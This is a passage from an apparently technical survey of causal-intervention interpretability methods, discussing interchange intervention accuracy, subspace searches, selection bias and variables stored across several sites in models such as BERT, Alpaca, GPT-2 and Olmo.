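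|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation and entailment | 64 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Negation and entailment | 128 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Negation and entailment | 256 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Entailment only | 64 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Entailment only | 128 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Entailment only | 256 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Identity of the first word | 64 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Identity of the first word | 128 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
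| Identity of the first word | 256 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

Layer affects accuracy far more than rank does. Between layers 7 and 9, the model with two variables gains 31 to 34 points, whereas changing the rank k within a layer changes its score by at most six. At layer 7, the entailment variable alone already reaches about 0.9, so the low score for the pair suggests that information about negation reaches the special token later.

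These accuracies were measured on the training pairs, and memorisation could have raised them, because at k = 256 a single subspace has 256 × 512 = 131,072 free parameters and there were only 24,000 training pairs for the two-variable model. Memorisation cannot explain the difference between layers, though, since the search at layer 7 had the same number of free parameters and reached at most 0.67.

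The fall in accuracy at layer 11 from 0.91 to 0.86 could come from crowding, a poor search or absorption into the answer, though absorption is at most partial. If the special token held only the answer by then, interventions on the entailment variable alone should also fail, because copying an answer gives the wrong result whenever base and source differ in negation. Interventions on that variable still score at least 0.97 at layer 11.

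The entailment subspace at layer 9, where accuracy peaks, splits into the identities of the two words (the search inside it reached 0.97 to 0.98), so the peak does not show that BERT has computed entailment by then. High accuracy at a given layer and token position can mean that the inputs to a variable have been gathered there, some layers before the network combines them.

### The price-tagging grid in Alpaca

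Wu and colleagues produced an early grid of accuracy by layer and token position for a large language model, using their price task. One training run took about an hour and a half on an A100 graphics processor. With three random seeds, covering all 2,560 sites of an 80-token prompt would take 11,520 processor-hours for a single hypothesis. They therefore tested only seven layers (0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30) and the tokens from the first digit of the price onwards. As a control, they added the token just before that digit, where the network's activations cannot yet contain information about whether the price is above or below a bound.

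The highest IIA in the grid was 0.90 for the hypothesis with only the lower bound and 0.86 for the one with both bounds, compared with 0.70 for the midpoint hypothesis and 0.72 for the bracket hypothesis. For the two hypotheses about bounds, high scores formed two clusters, one around layer 10 at position 75, a token or two after the price, and the other at the last token in later layers. Most other cells were near the floor. The midpoint and bracket hypotheses had middling scores across all positions.

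Accuracy dropped sharply at positions 76 to 79, the tokens between the two clusters. Attention can copy information directly from position 75 to the last token, so the information need not pass through these tokens. Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca finishes both comparisons around position 75 and layer 10 and later copies the results to the last token. They sampled only every fifth layer, so the actual layer could be anywhere from about 6 to 14.

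Several controls support this account. Replacing the learned rotation with a random one at layer 10 and position 75 lowered the IIA for both bounds from 0.83 to 0.53. Adding irrelevant sentences before the prompt barely changed the pattern, and the old and new grids had a correlation of 0.99. Even on 1,000 prompts that Alpaca answered wrongly, the correlation was 0.84.

Wu and colleagues also trained subspaces on prompts that ask for "yes" or "no" and tested them on prompts that ask for "True" or "False". The best IIA was 0.83, but accuracy fell at the last token in the highest layers. Excluding that region raised the correlation with the original grid from 0.87 to 0.92. The subspaces there apparently depend on the answer words as well as the comparisons, as expected so close to the output. The cluster at position 75 is better evidence for the hypothesis because it lies several tokens before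 the answer and remained when the answer words changed.

The evidence against the rivals is weaker than it looks from the numbers. The midpoint and the bracket depend only on the two bounds, which come before the price in the prompt, so Alpaca could store either variable at those earlier tokens and attention could copy it from there later. The grid leaves out those positions, except for the single control token. It is a fair test of where Alpaca compares the price with the bounds, but it could have missed a stored midpoint. As a control, Wu and colleagues also ran their method on a randomly initialised network of the same size, but only at its first layer.

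### Localisation in MIB

The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues takes the opposite approach, with every layer but only two token positions per task. At each layer they keep the better position, then report both the mean over layers and the best layer. The gap between the two figures shows how localised a variable is. Some of their results, in percent:

| Variable | Model | Full swap: mean (best) | DAS: mean (best) |
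|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of the correct option | Gemma-2 2B | 61 (100) | 95 (97) |
| Position of the correct option | Gemma-2 2B | 44 (77) | 77 (93) |
| Position of the correct option | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 49 (99) | 78 (100) |
| Carry in two-digit addition | Llama-3.1 8B | 35 (45) | 54 (65) |
| Country of a city | Gemma-2 2B | 49 (57) | 57 (67) |

In the multiple-choice task, the two token positions are the letter of the correct option and the last token of the prompt. The position variable behaves much like P in the toy network. In Gemma, DAS finds it in the middle layers, first at the letter of the correct option and then at the last token. This fits the hypothesis that the model determines which option is correct and then looks up its letter. In Qwen, even a full swap reaches 99% at the best layer, so the result can't come from a flexible search for a subspace. At that layer, the state seems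 to contain the position of the answer and little else that affects the output.

The letter of the correct option is a less informative variable. Swapping the full hidden state of the last token at the last layer reaches 100% accuracy, which Mueller and colleagues call "logically guaranteed". DAS succeeds at almost every layer, probably in part because the letter is the input at the option's own token in early layers and the answer at the last token in late layers. DAS also intervened on half of the hidden state's dimensions. A mean accuracy of 95% is therefore weak evidence of where the model looks up the letter.

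An intervention at the last token can appear to locate the carry in an addition problem when it may only be copying a digit of the answer. Mueller and colleagues first used pairs that differ in the carry but keep other parts of the sum fixed. On these pairs, the carry seemed to appear at the last token in Llama's middle layers. But if the base is 17 + 25 = 42 and the source is 11 + 21 = 32, removing the carry from the base should give 32, and so does copying the tens digit of the source's answer. If the source is instead 30 + 47 = 77, removing the carry still gives 32, while copying the tens digit gives 72. On random pairs of this kind, the method failed completely. They conclude that the middle layers probably hold the tens digit of the answer. The model may have no carry variable, or it may encode one nonlinearly.

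For the attributes of cities, Mueller and colleagues used two kinds of source. The first is a question about a different attribute of a city. With these sources, DAS reached a high IIA for the country in layers 18 and 19 of Gemma, but full swaps did poorly at the last token in late layers, where they copy the answer to the wrong question. The second is a Wikipedia sentence that mentions the city but contains no question. This is a harder test because the last token holds no answer to copy. Accuracy was generally lower with these sources, but DAS still found the country at the last token of the city's name in the middle layers.

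### A grid across languages

Newer studies of grammar train a separate subspace for each combination of layer and position in a sentence template. This is practical because the subspaces have rank one and the training runs are short. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), for example, covers all 12 layers of a small language model and six template positions, with only 80 training steps for each of the 72 combinations.

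In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to 15 languages and four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. One of their three constructions is the filler-gap dependency, in which a word such as "what" stands for a missing object later in the sentence. "I know that she saw" needs an object such as "the dog", but "I know what she saw" can end there. They tested this contrast in English, French, German, Dutch, Italian, Russian and Bulgarian.

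The measure compares how much a swap raises the probability of the source's continuation with how much it lowers the probability of the base's, so its values are not directly comparable with IIA. The grids show a clear diagonal. Swaps work at the first position that differs ("that" or "what") in early layers, at intermediate positions in middle layers, and at the last position in late layers. The agreement of verbs and pronouns with an earlier noun shows the same pattern.

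All the training pairs are minimal, so the two ends of the diagonal could be the uninformative corners. The controls partly address this. A direction learned in one language also works in others, and significantly better than on unrelated constructions or with arbitrary continuations such as "dog" and "give". This makes it unlikely that the early sites hold only the identity of one English word. Boguraev and colleagues acknowledge that multilingual models might still store translations of a word along similar directions, but they point out that transfer is stronger between languages with similar grammar.

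The test for the late sites replaces the trained continuations with other grammatical ones, such as "has" and "have" instead of "is" and "are". The directions for verb agreement transferred significantly better to these new words than to arbitrary ones. The directions for filler-gap sentences also transferred better to the new words, but the difference was not significant at most positions. The diagonal is good evidence of how the contrast moves through the network, but for filler-gap sentences it is less certain that the late sites hold something more abstract than a preference for particular next words.

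### The bias from picking the best cell

Most of these studies summarise a grid by its highest value, which is biased upwards. Suppose no site in a grid of 32 layers by 10 positions has any effect, so the true IIA is 50% everywhere. If a researcher tests each cell on 100 pairs, the standard error is 5 points, and the highest score among 320 independent cells will typically be about 64%. Keeping the best of three random seeds for each cell raises this to about 66%, because the maximum is then taken over 960 scores. On 100 new pairs, the highest-scoring cell will score 50% on average.

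The location of the maximum is also unreliable. If eight neighbouring layers all have a true IIA of 80%, the highest score among them will be about 86% on 100 pairs, and which layer gets it depends on chance. The bias is smaller in real experiments because cells are not independent. Neighbouring layers have similar states, and researchers usually test them on the same pairs. Using more test pairs also reduces the bias. With 1,000 pairs per cell, as in the price task, the maximum in the first example would be about 55%, so selection cannot explain the price task's scores of 0.86 and 0.90.

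Choosing the layer and token position on one set of pairs and scoring them on another avoids this selection bias. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured the bias for probes on models of brain recordings. Choosing the layer on validation data instead of test data lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst of 36 cases. In nine cases, an intermediate layer had appeared to beat the final output only because the layer was chosen on test data. These are probe scores, so the size of the bias may differ for IIA, but the cause is the same.

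*Hidden APIs in Language Models* (2026) fixes the intervention layer and position on validation data before testing, and publishes the curve over all layers. The chosen layer is 19, but scores are high from about layer 16 to layer 23. The result therefore does not depend on one lucky combination of layer and position, and the exact layer number means little.

The procedure works equally well for negative results. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looked for a carry variable in two versions of a language model. It compared four layers and two positions, chose the best site and random seed on 256 tuning pairs, and scored the result on 64 new pairs. The IIA was 1.6% (1 of 64) for one version and 12.5% (8 of 64) for the other. The tuning scores were also low, at 3.1% and 9.4%. The search covered only eight sites, so the carry could still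 be somewhere else.

A researcher can also choose the layer without using intervention results. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) picks the layer whose states best reconstruct the difference between paired inputs, so the choice cannot favour a site because a swap happened to work there. The paper acknowledges that this criterion favours the layer where the information is most plainly present, while the network may use it elsewhere.

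Separate data sets do not help if the pairs used for the search fail to distinguish between hypotheses. One hypothesis in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* is that a model chooses a pronoun by retrieving the one the text used for that person. In a search over every second layer of Gemma-2-9B, this hypothesis reached an IIA of 1.00 at layer 10. Retraining at that layer on pairs designed to isolate the mechanism gave an IIA of only 0.52. The search had used mixed data, on which different mechanisms often predict the same pronoun, so much of the drop may come from the harder pairs and not from selection.

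## Low accuracy from a wrong hypothesis or a failed search

When IIA stays low at every rank, layer and position, a researcher may suspect that the network encodes the variable in an unusual way, such as nonlinearly or across several sites. Four more ordinary explanations need excluding first:

- The network does not compute the variable.
- It computes the variable on some inputs and solves the others differently.
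- It performs the task too badly for any algorithm to predict its outputs.
- A suitable subspace exists, but gradient descent missed it.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) notes that users of DAS take a low-loss alignment map as sufficient evidence for a hypothesis. A high loss is much weaker evidence against the hypothesis. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), which looks for the cause of interference between skills in language models, concludes from its null results that an unsuccessful search rules out only the interventions tested.

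Poor task performance is the easiest of the four to exclude. Each swap involves two inputs, so a network that answers 85% of inputs correctly, as Alpaca does on the price task, gets both right in only 72% of random pairs if its errors are independent. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) drops every network with task accuracy below 99% before running DAS. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) keeps the network and draws its 10,000 training pairs from inputs the network answers correctly.

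A hypothesis that holds for only some inputs loses accuracy in the same way. Suppose the network follows the hypothesised algorithm on 70% of inputs, and a swap works only if both inputs are among that 70%. IIA is then 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, or 49%, on pairs whose answer should change.

### Three-number addition in GPT-2 small

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without errors. They tested high-level models that each had a single intermediate variable, which was one of the numbers (X, Y or Z), the sum of two of them, or the sum of all three. At each layer, DAS searched the residual stream of all six prompt tokens together, so it could also find a variable spread over several tokens.

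DAS could locate each of the three numbers separately up to layer 4, but only the full sum at layer 11. Between these layers, X + Y and Z had the highest accuracies apart from the full sum, but no hypothesis about a single number or a pair was fully accurate. Pîslar and colleagues suggest that X + Y does better than the other pairs because the network has access to X, but not Z, when it processes Y.

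The results were stable for k = 64, 128 and 256, so too low a rank is unlikely to explain the low accuracy at the middle layers. The full sum had perfect accuracy at every layer, so the search, which used 256,000 training pairs, can succeed at the middle layers. This accuracy isn't evidence of how the network adds, because a subspace containing all three numbers can transfer the source's answer before the network adds them.

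Pîslar and colleagues conclude that a middle layer represents different quantities for different inputs. An average IIA can't distinguish this from a layer that holds a half-finished sum on every input. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to know which pairs fail.

### Combining high-level models by input

The paper therefore assigns different inputs to different high-level models. For each hypothesis, it tries swaps between all 1,000 possible inputs and gives each pair of inputs a weight of 1 if the swap succeeds in both directions, 0.5 if it succeeds in only one and 0 if it succeeds in neither. It then builds a group of inputs for that hypothesis, starting with those with the most successful swaps, and stops before the average weight within the group falls below a chosen threshold. It assigns the largest group to its hypothesis and repeats the procedure on the remaining inputs.

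Any remaining inputs go to the model whose only variable is the full sum. This model is always accurate but explains nothing about the intermediate steps. Coverage is the share of inputs assigned to the other models. Raising the accuracy threshold generally lowers coverage, so a combined model's IIA means little unless the researcher also reports its coverage.

At layer 7, combinations covered more inputs than single hypotheses at thresholds from 0.9 to 1, but not at 0.8. They also clearly covered more on a second task, evaluating logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", which has 64 possible inputs. At layer 10 and a threshold of 1, single hypotheses covered at most about half of these inputs, while one combination of two hypotheses covered 75% and another covered 88%.

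These figures omit swaps between inputs in different groups. For example, if the 75% consisted of groups of 32 and 16 inputs, the pairs within groups would make up only about 31% of all pairs. A combined model can therefore have perfect accuracy even when the method leaves out most of the possible swaps.

The method also chooses the groups after seeing which swaps succeed, so some of the coverage may be due to chance. If 70% of the pairs among 1,000 inputs succeeded at random, the largest group without a failure would have only about 25 inputs. But with 64 inputs and a 90% success rate, the largest such group could contain roughly 40% of the inputs. Testing a grouping requires checking whether it predicts success on inputs that weren't used to form it.

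### Finding the inputs on which a hypothesis holds

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) add this test in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They keep only inputs that the network answers correctly, find a candidate alignment, and try swaps between all pairs of inputs in a sample. Two inputs are consistent if the swap succeeds in both directions. They then use a greedy search to look for large groups, or buckets, in which at least 98% of pairs are consistent, and train a classifier to predict the bucket of an unseen input.

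Their first example is a version of GPT-2 small trained to compute (o1 AND o2) OR o3, where each variable is true half the time. At layer 7 and token position 77, DAS found a direction for the final answer with an IIA of about 0.78. The buckets showed that swaps worked when o1 AND o2 had the same value in both inputs, but mostly failed when the values differed.

This pattern suggests that the direction holds o3. When o1 AND o2 is false, the answer equals o3, so copying o3 has the same effect as copying the answer. If the source's o3 is true, the swap always gives the predicted answer. If it is false, the swap works only when base and source have the same value of o1 AND o2, which happens with probability (3/4)² + (1/4)² = 0.625. The expected IIA is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.81, close to the measured 0.78. Li and colleagues also located o3 at this site in a separate search.

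Geiger and colleagues suggest interpreting an IIA below 100% as a degree of approximation and using it to rank rival hypotheses. The logic example shows why the ranking is more useful than the score. The site in that example encodes only one of the values used to compute the final answer, but its IIA of 0.78 for the final answer could be misread as meaning that it mostly encodes that answer.

In the second example, the prompt gives Gemma-2-2B-Instruct ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and asks who filled a particular container. The hypothesis is that the model finds the position of the right statement in the list, then retrieves the name from there. Li and colleagues swapped the full activation at the last token in layer 15, so a failed subspace search cannot explain the failures.

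Only 24% of pairs were consistent. The good bucket contained mainly questions about the first three statements and the last one. If swaps worked only between these four positions, 16% of pairs would be consistent, so this group accounts for much of the total. On unseen inputs, keeping only questions about these four positions gave an IIA of 90%. Selecting inputs with a classifier on features of the model's hidden states gave 98%, although a classifier can also raise IIA by admitting fewer inputs. The hypothesis therefore seems to hold for the first three statements and the last one, but not for those in between.

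Each bucket needs its own baseline accuracy. In the logic task, the answer is always true when o1 AND o2 is true, so a swap that did nothing would have perfect accuracy in that bucket. The bucket where o1 AND o2 is false provides better evidence because the answer there varies with o3.

The baseline matters even more in the third example, which tests whether a subspace in Llama-3.1-8B holds the language spoken in a city. IIA on held-out data was only 14.3%, but it was about 98% within a bucket of English-speaking cities and within one of Spanish-speaking cities. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace captures a few coarse language clusters. However, swapping the language between two cities that share it should change nothing, so a swap with no effect would succeed for every such pair. It would fail for all other pairs, which would also produce buckets for the most common languages.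 The 98% is therefore not evidence that the subspace holds even those two languages.

### An unresolved search for the carry

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, by Niall Dalton, searched for a carry in two versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, one after supervised fine-tuning and one after further training that included reinforcement learning. The models write out their reasoning, and the search used Boundless DAS at points just after one column of the sum and just before the next. It found no carry, and these methods can't determine whether the hypothesis was wrong or the search failed.

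The pairs are controlled. For example, the base could be 5123 + 1114 = 6237 and the source 2139 + 4128 = 6267. Both answers end in 7, but only the source carries a 1 into the tens column. Copying the carry should change the base's answer to 6247, leaving every other digit the same. The predicted answer always differs from the original, so the baseline accuracy is zero on problems the model solves.

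Dalton trained on 1,024 pairs, and the best site for both versions was at layer 7, just before the target column:

| | After supervised fine-tuning | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Learned rank, out of 4,096 | 2,137 (52.2%) | 2,102 (51.3%) |
| Exact predicted answer, 256 tuning pairs | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| Exact predicted answer, 64 held-out pairs | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Target digit changed | 1.6% | 14.1% |
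| All other digits preserved | 62.5% | 90.3% |

With 64 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the final version's 12.5% accuracy runs from about 6% to 23%, which is consistent with a weak effect but not with reliable control of the carry. In the earlier version, the swap often changed digits it should have left alone and almost never changed the right one.

Poor arithmetic is unlikely to be the cause. On 100 problems with two or four digits, the two versions answered 99% and 98% correctly without written reasoning.

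A failed search remains possible. The low tuning accuracy shows that the low held-out accuracy wasn't just due to an unlucky sample of pairs, but it doesn't show whether DAS fitted its training pairs. A subspace of rank 2,137 has about 4.2 million free parameters, or roughly 4,100 for each training pair, so the search could have memorised those pairs without finding the carry. It could also have failed to fit them at all. The learned ranks are another reason to doubt the search. In the successful runs on the price task, the subspace shrank to 5 to 10% of the hidden state. If Dalton's searches started at half the width of the hidden state, their boundaries hardly moved.

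The search may also have missed the right site, because it covered only eight sites. Dalton separately tried full swaps, screening 31 layer boundaries and spans of one, two or eight tokens on 16 problems. The chosen swap, at layer 27, never produced the exact predicted answer on 64 new problems. This result makes it less likely that optimiser failure is the whole explanation. But screening 93 combinations on only 16 problems could easily have missed a better site.

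The hypothesis could be wrong entirely, or only about where the carry is. Once the written reasoning states a carry, the model can read it from the text at later tokens, so a swap at one point may have no effect. Both versions of the model rely heavily on this text. Dalton gave them complete but incorrect reasoning for ten problems that both could solve without it. The earlier version repeated the wrong answer all ten times and the final version seven times.

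Probes found little evidence of a clear carry variable during the reasoning. At the end of the prompt, they identified the incoming carry with 71% and 74% accuracy, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. Two thirds of the way through the reasoning, accuracy was 57% and 61%. Dalton also leaves open the possibility that the carry is spread over several sites or encoded nonlinearly. The null result is compatible with both explanations but is not evidence for either.

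DAS can find carries in a simpler setting. In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) trained a recurrent network with a 16-dimensional state to add two 4-bit numbers. DAS located the three internal carries with an average IIA of 0.991 over five seeds, and in one run their subspaces had 2, 8 and 4 dimensions. The network reads the bits from right to left and has to pass each carry through its state, so the right site is easy to predict. The result shows that carries pose no special difficulty for DAS, but it does not show that 1,024 pairs are enough to find one in 4,096 dimensions.

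### Checking whether the search failed

A full swap on minimal pairs is a good first check because it has nothing to learn. Tanyel and Ayvaz use full swaps as the reference for every learned intervention for this reason. If the full swap works and DAS fails at the same site, the site contains the variable, and the problem is the search, the rank or the assumption of linearity. If both fail, trying other sites is usually more promising than training longer. (A learned subspace can sometimes have an effect where the full swap has none, but that effect then needs its own explanation.)

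Repeating the search with several random seeds helps if some runs get stuck. If each run has a 30% chance of finding a suitable subspace, the chance that every run misses it is 34% with three runs and 3% with ten. A large spread between seeds suggests that the search is unreliable. Uniformly low scores are less informative, because every run may have the same weakness.

The search's starting point also matters, since swapping a random low-rank subspace barely changes the variable at first. *Beyond the Readout* starts from a random subspace within the principal components that explain 90% of the variance in the hidden states, so the initial swap acts on directions along which the inputs differ. This could be a disadvantage if the network stores the variable in a low-variance direction.

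Researchers should compare IIA on training pairs with IIA on held-out pairs. High accuracy on the training pairs but low accuracy on the held-out pairs indicates memorisation, which calls for more training pairs or a lower rank. If both are low, the search may have stopped too early, and training should continue until the loss stops falling. Nonlinear alignment maps can take especially long to converge. If both stay low after longer training and with more seeds, it is less plausible that a linear subspace at that site encodes the variable.

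None of these checks shows that the search would have found the variable if it were there. To test this, a researcher can run the same procedure on a variable known to be present. The simplest test uses a site in one of the grid's two uninformative corners, where the variable is an input token or the answer. If the procedure fails there, the search has a problem. The full sum served as this test in the GPT-2 experiment.

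Some networks have an internal variable that theory specifies exactly. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) used a transformer trained to predict sequences from a process with three hidden states. The best possible predictor must track the probability of each state. The three probabilities sum to one, so the variable has two degrees of freedom. Rank-2 DAS found a subspace in which swaps gave nearly ideal predictions, with a mean squared error of 0.0019.

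A probe fitted by ordinary least squares decoded these probabilities very accurately, but interventions along its directions had an error of 0.214, over 100 times that of DAS. The probe gave large weights to directions that the network does not use and along which the hidden states hardly vary. A suitable penalty on large weights reduced the intervention error to 0.0020. A researcher who did not already know that the variable was present could have mistaken the first probe's failure for evidence that it was absent.

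A researcher can also train a network to represent a variable at a chosen site. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) introduced a method for this, interchange intervention training, which trains the network's weights until interventions at that site have the effects that the high-level model predicts. To give the variable a known rank, the researcher would choose a W with k columns and keep it fixed during training.

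The training must also prevent the rest of the network from computing the same variable. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) found in *InterpBench* that, under the original method, components outside the intended algorithm could still affect the output. They added a penalty for any change in the output when they intervened on those components, and used this version to build a benchmark of 86 transformers with known algorithms. They assigned variables to whole attention heads and feed-forward layers, so the benchmark tests whether a method finds the right component but not whether it recovers the right rank.

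A planted control should match the original search in hidden-state width, number of training pairs, seeds and training steps. For the carry study, one could plant a carry of known rank at layer 7 of a copy of Olmo and run the same search with 1,024 pairs. If the search missed it, the original null would be weak evidence about Olmo. Finding it would make the null stronger evidence, but a planted variable may have a stronger and cleaner effect than one that arises in ordinary training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this problem for a different measurement by planting signals of known size. An equivalent test for DAS would weaken the planted variable step by step to find the smallest effect the search can detect.

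## Variables stored at several sites

Most of the searches described so far copied from one site at a time. They can all fail even though the network computes the variable, because the value may not depend on any one site. There are three ways this can happen:

- **Redundant copies:** several sites each hold the whole value, and later layers combine what they read from them.
- **Split storage:** different sites hold different parts, and no part determines the value alone.
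- **Recomputation:** no site keeps the value, and each token that needs it works it out again from earlier tokens.

### A majority vote and a split bit

Suppose three positions each hold a copy of a bit, and the network outputs the majority value. If the bit is 0 in the base and 1 in the source, a full swap at one position changes only one copy to 1, so the output stays 0. A full swap at any two positions changes the output to 1.

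Suppose two positions hold random bits u and v, and the network outputs u XOR v. Swapping only the activation at u's position makes the network output the source's u XOR the base's v. This matches the source's output only if both inputs have the same v, which happens for half of all pairs.

| Full swap at | Copies: random pairs | Copies: pairs whose bit differs | Split: random pairs | Split: pairs whose bit differs |
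|---|---|---|---|---|
| No site | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| One site | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Two sites | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On random pairs, a single-site swap stays at the 50% baseline in both networks. It never changes the majority network's output, but it changes the split network's output on half of the pairs, often wrongly. If u and v both differ between base and source, the bit is the same in both, but swapping u alone flips it. Counting changed outputs as well as correct ones can therefore help to distinguish copies of a variable from parts of it.

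Accuracy also depends on how base and source inputs are paired. If the base and source in every pair differ in u but agree on v, swapping u alone gives 100% accuracy, which wrongly suggests that u holds the whole bit.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) discusses overdetermination, where an effect has several causes and each would be sufficient alone. For example, a network might output 1 if any of the three copies is 1, rather than following the majority. Swapping one copy can then turn a 0 into a 1, but turning a 1 into a 0 requires swapping all three. On pairs whose bit differs, a single-site swap scores 50%, and every failure is a 1 that should have become a 0. Reporting accuracy separately for each direction would reveal this.

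### The joint-swap test

These examples suggest testing full swaps on minimal pairs, first at each site alone and then at small sets of sites together. If no single site gives reliable control but a small set does, the network probably stores the variable at several sites.

When a variable is stored at several sites, raising the rank k at one site can't reach the other copies, because even a full swap of all d dimensions changes only that site. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* searched for a carry and did not find one, but a wider subspace would not have reached a copy of the carry at another token. Its joint full swaps of several neighbouring tokens could still have missed copies at distant tokens.

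A short piece of algebra in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) shows why replacing one position completely may not be enough. Let f(h, K) be the network's score for an answer, where h is the state at the swapped site and K stands for the states at all other positions in that layer. Then

`f(h_source, K_source) − f(h_base, K_base) = [f(h_source, K_base) − f(h_base, K_base)] + [f(h_source, K_source) − f(h_source, K_base)]`

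The left side is the total difference between the two runs. The first bracket is the effect of the full swap, and the second is the effect of then changing everything else. In the majority network, the first bracket is zero for each individual site.

Swapping every position at a layer also sets K to its value in the source run. The later layers then compute what they would in the source run, so the network gives the source's answer. On minimal pairs, this is also the predicted answer, so if the network answers the source correctly, IIA is 100% at every layer for any variable. Even a partial swap across all positions can have the same effect, as with the full sum in the GPT-2 addition experiment from *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*.

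A successful joint swap, even of a small set of sites, is informative only if the set leaves out some of the positions where the two runs differ. The researcher should also remove the sites one at a time to check whether each is necessary.

The split bit also has a trivial version. Before a network combines two input bits A and B, their tokens together determine A XOR B, so swapping both tokens works in any network that solves the task. As with single sites, the remedy is to use input pairs in which a token outside the swapped set changes the variable.

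Swapping a whole layer must succeed, so its success proves nothing about a particular variable. Therefore, if no single position works at some layer, the difference between the runs must involve several positions there. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) reports such a gap in a vision-language model. Swapping the token that names a shape redirects the answer up to about layer 20, and swapping a later colon does so from layer 23, with a peak of 78.6% at layer 24. No single token between those two changes the answer at any layer. The paper concludes that the information is spread over several tokens as it travels. Joint swaps between layers 20 and 23 could show whether each of those tokens holds a copy of the information or only part of it.

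Single-site swaps can also fail because of how a study measures the output. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) examines a transformer that predicts labels for rows of a table. With one test row, restoring the state at its label position recovered 100% of the original output, and restoring any other position did not. With 64 test rows, restoring the best of 328 positions recovered little. The measure in that case averages over all 64 predictions, so restoring one position could hardly recover the original output, regardless of how the network stores each row's information.

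### Backup copies and unused copies

Some of the clearest evidence for a backup copy comes from blocking attention. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) studies prompts that assign objects to boxes and then ask, for example, which box the medicine is in. The model answers 98% of these questions correctly. The experiment prevents the last position from reading certain earlier tokens:

| Tokens that the last position cannot read | Accuracy |
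|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| The queried object ("medicine") | 37% |
| The token after it | 97% |
| Both | 8% |

If the two losses added up, blocking both tokens would leave 36%. It actually left 8%, which suggests that the token after the object carries much of the same information, and that the model can use it when it cannot read the object itself. Testing that token alone would have made it look irrelevant. Blocking attention removes information instead of replacing it with information from the source, so the experiment shows that the model depends on information from these tokens but does not identify which variable they hold.

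A model can also store a copy of a variable without using it. *Slot Machines* (2026) examines prompts that describe several characters in turn and finds that the tokens describing one character also hold information about the previous one. The source prompt exchanges the names of the first and third characters. Swapping the states at those two characters' own tokens moves the model's answer towards the source's. Swapping them at the tokens of the second and fourth characters, which hold the extra copies, has no effect. Redundancy, as in the majority network, could explain this lack of effect. It is less likely, though, because the extra copies do not prevent the answer from changing when the states at the characters' own tokens are swapped.

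A model can also use two copies of a variable by matching one against the other. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies how Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers questions about stories in which two characters fill containers with drinks. The model marks each drink as first or second in the story. It stores one copy of the mark beside the drink, as an address, and brings another to the last token of the prompt, as a pointer. Attention then retrieves the drink whose address matches the pointer.

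In one example, the base answer is "coffee" and the source answer is "tea". Swapping the last token's state between layers 34 and 52 makes the model answer "beer", the other drink in the base story, because the swap changes the pointer but not the drinks it can point to. After layer 56, the same swap gives "tea", because the model has already retrieved the drink. The "tea" result held in all 80 test cases.

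Swapping a single site is enough here, and a joint swap could hide the effect. If a researcher exchanged the addresses along with the pointer, the two would still match, and the model should still answer "coffee". Predicting the result of a joint swap therefore requires a high-level model that includes both copies.

### A state split into partial products

Split storage arises naturally when a transformer combines a long sequence step by step. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to follow sequences of up to 100 permutations of three or five objects and give the objects' order after each permutation.

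Many of the models appear to combine neighbouring permutations first. With eight permutations a1 to a8, the idealised algorithm works like this:

| After layer | Partial products that determine the final order | Number of sites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a1a2, a3a4, a5a6, a7a8 | 4 |
| 2 | a1a2a3a4, a5a6a7a8 | 2 |
| 3 | a1a2a3a4a5a6a7a8 | 1 |

After layer 1, no single site stores the final order, but changing any one of the four products changes that order. A single-site swap would therefore often change the answer, but not to the predicted one.

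Li, Guo and Andreas tested this by changing the first permutation and then restoring the original states at all positions up to some token, one layer at a time. In deeper layers, they had to restore exponentially longer prefixes to recover the original answer, as expected from the algorithm. When they deleted single positions instead, almost every deletion in early layers did serious damage, while in later layers the important positions were further apart. This is what one would expect if each position held part of the variable, since deleting one of three full copies in the majority network would do no harm as long as the other two still agreed.

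Other models computed the parity of the final order (whether reaching it takes an even or odd number of exchanges) separately, in about layers 3 to 5. Restoring a prefix in the middle layers of these models worked when the original and altered sequences had the same final parity, but not fully when the parities differed. Averaging over both kinds of pairs would make the joint swap look half successful, even though it transfers one part of the answer well and leaves out the other.

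### Counting in recurrent networks and transformers

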